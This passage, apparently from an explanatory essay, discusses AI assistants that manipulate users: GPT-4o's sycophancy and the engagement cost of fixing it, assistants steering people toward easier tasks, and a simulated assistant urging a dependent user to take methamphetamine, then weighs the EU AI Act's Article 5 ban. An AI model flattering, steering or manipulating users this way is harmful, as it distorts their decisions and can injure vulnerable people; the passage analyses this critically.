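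OpenAI has accepted a commercial loss at least once. Platformer reports that the changes that made ChatGPT less sycophantic after the trouble with GPT-4o also reduced engagement. This suggests the company will accept less use of its product when the harm is serious and public. If an assistant steered people towards easier tasks, few would notice or complain, so the company would face much less pressure to accept a similar loss.

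### Could the EU's ban on manipulation apply?

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

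An assistant that encouraged a dependent user to take methamphetamine, as one did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, could well be illegal. Owen's button almost certainly would not be, because he can see what it offers and a search for flats does him no significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company could not defend itself simply by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. It could still dispute whether a manipulative habit that emerged from training meets the word "purposefully". Steering that cost each of a million users a few pounds would probably remain legal, because the harm to any one person would be too small.
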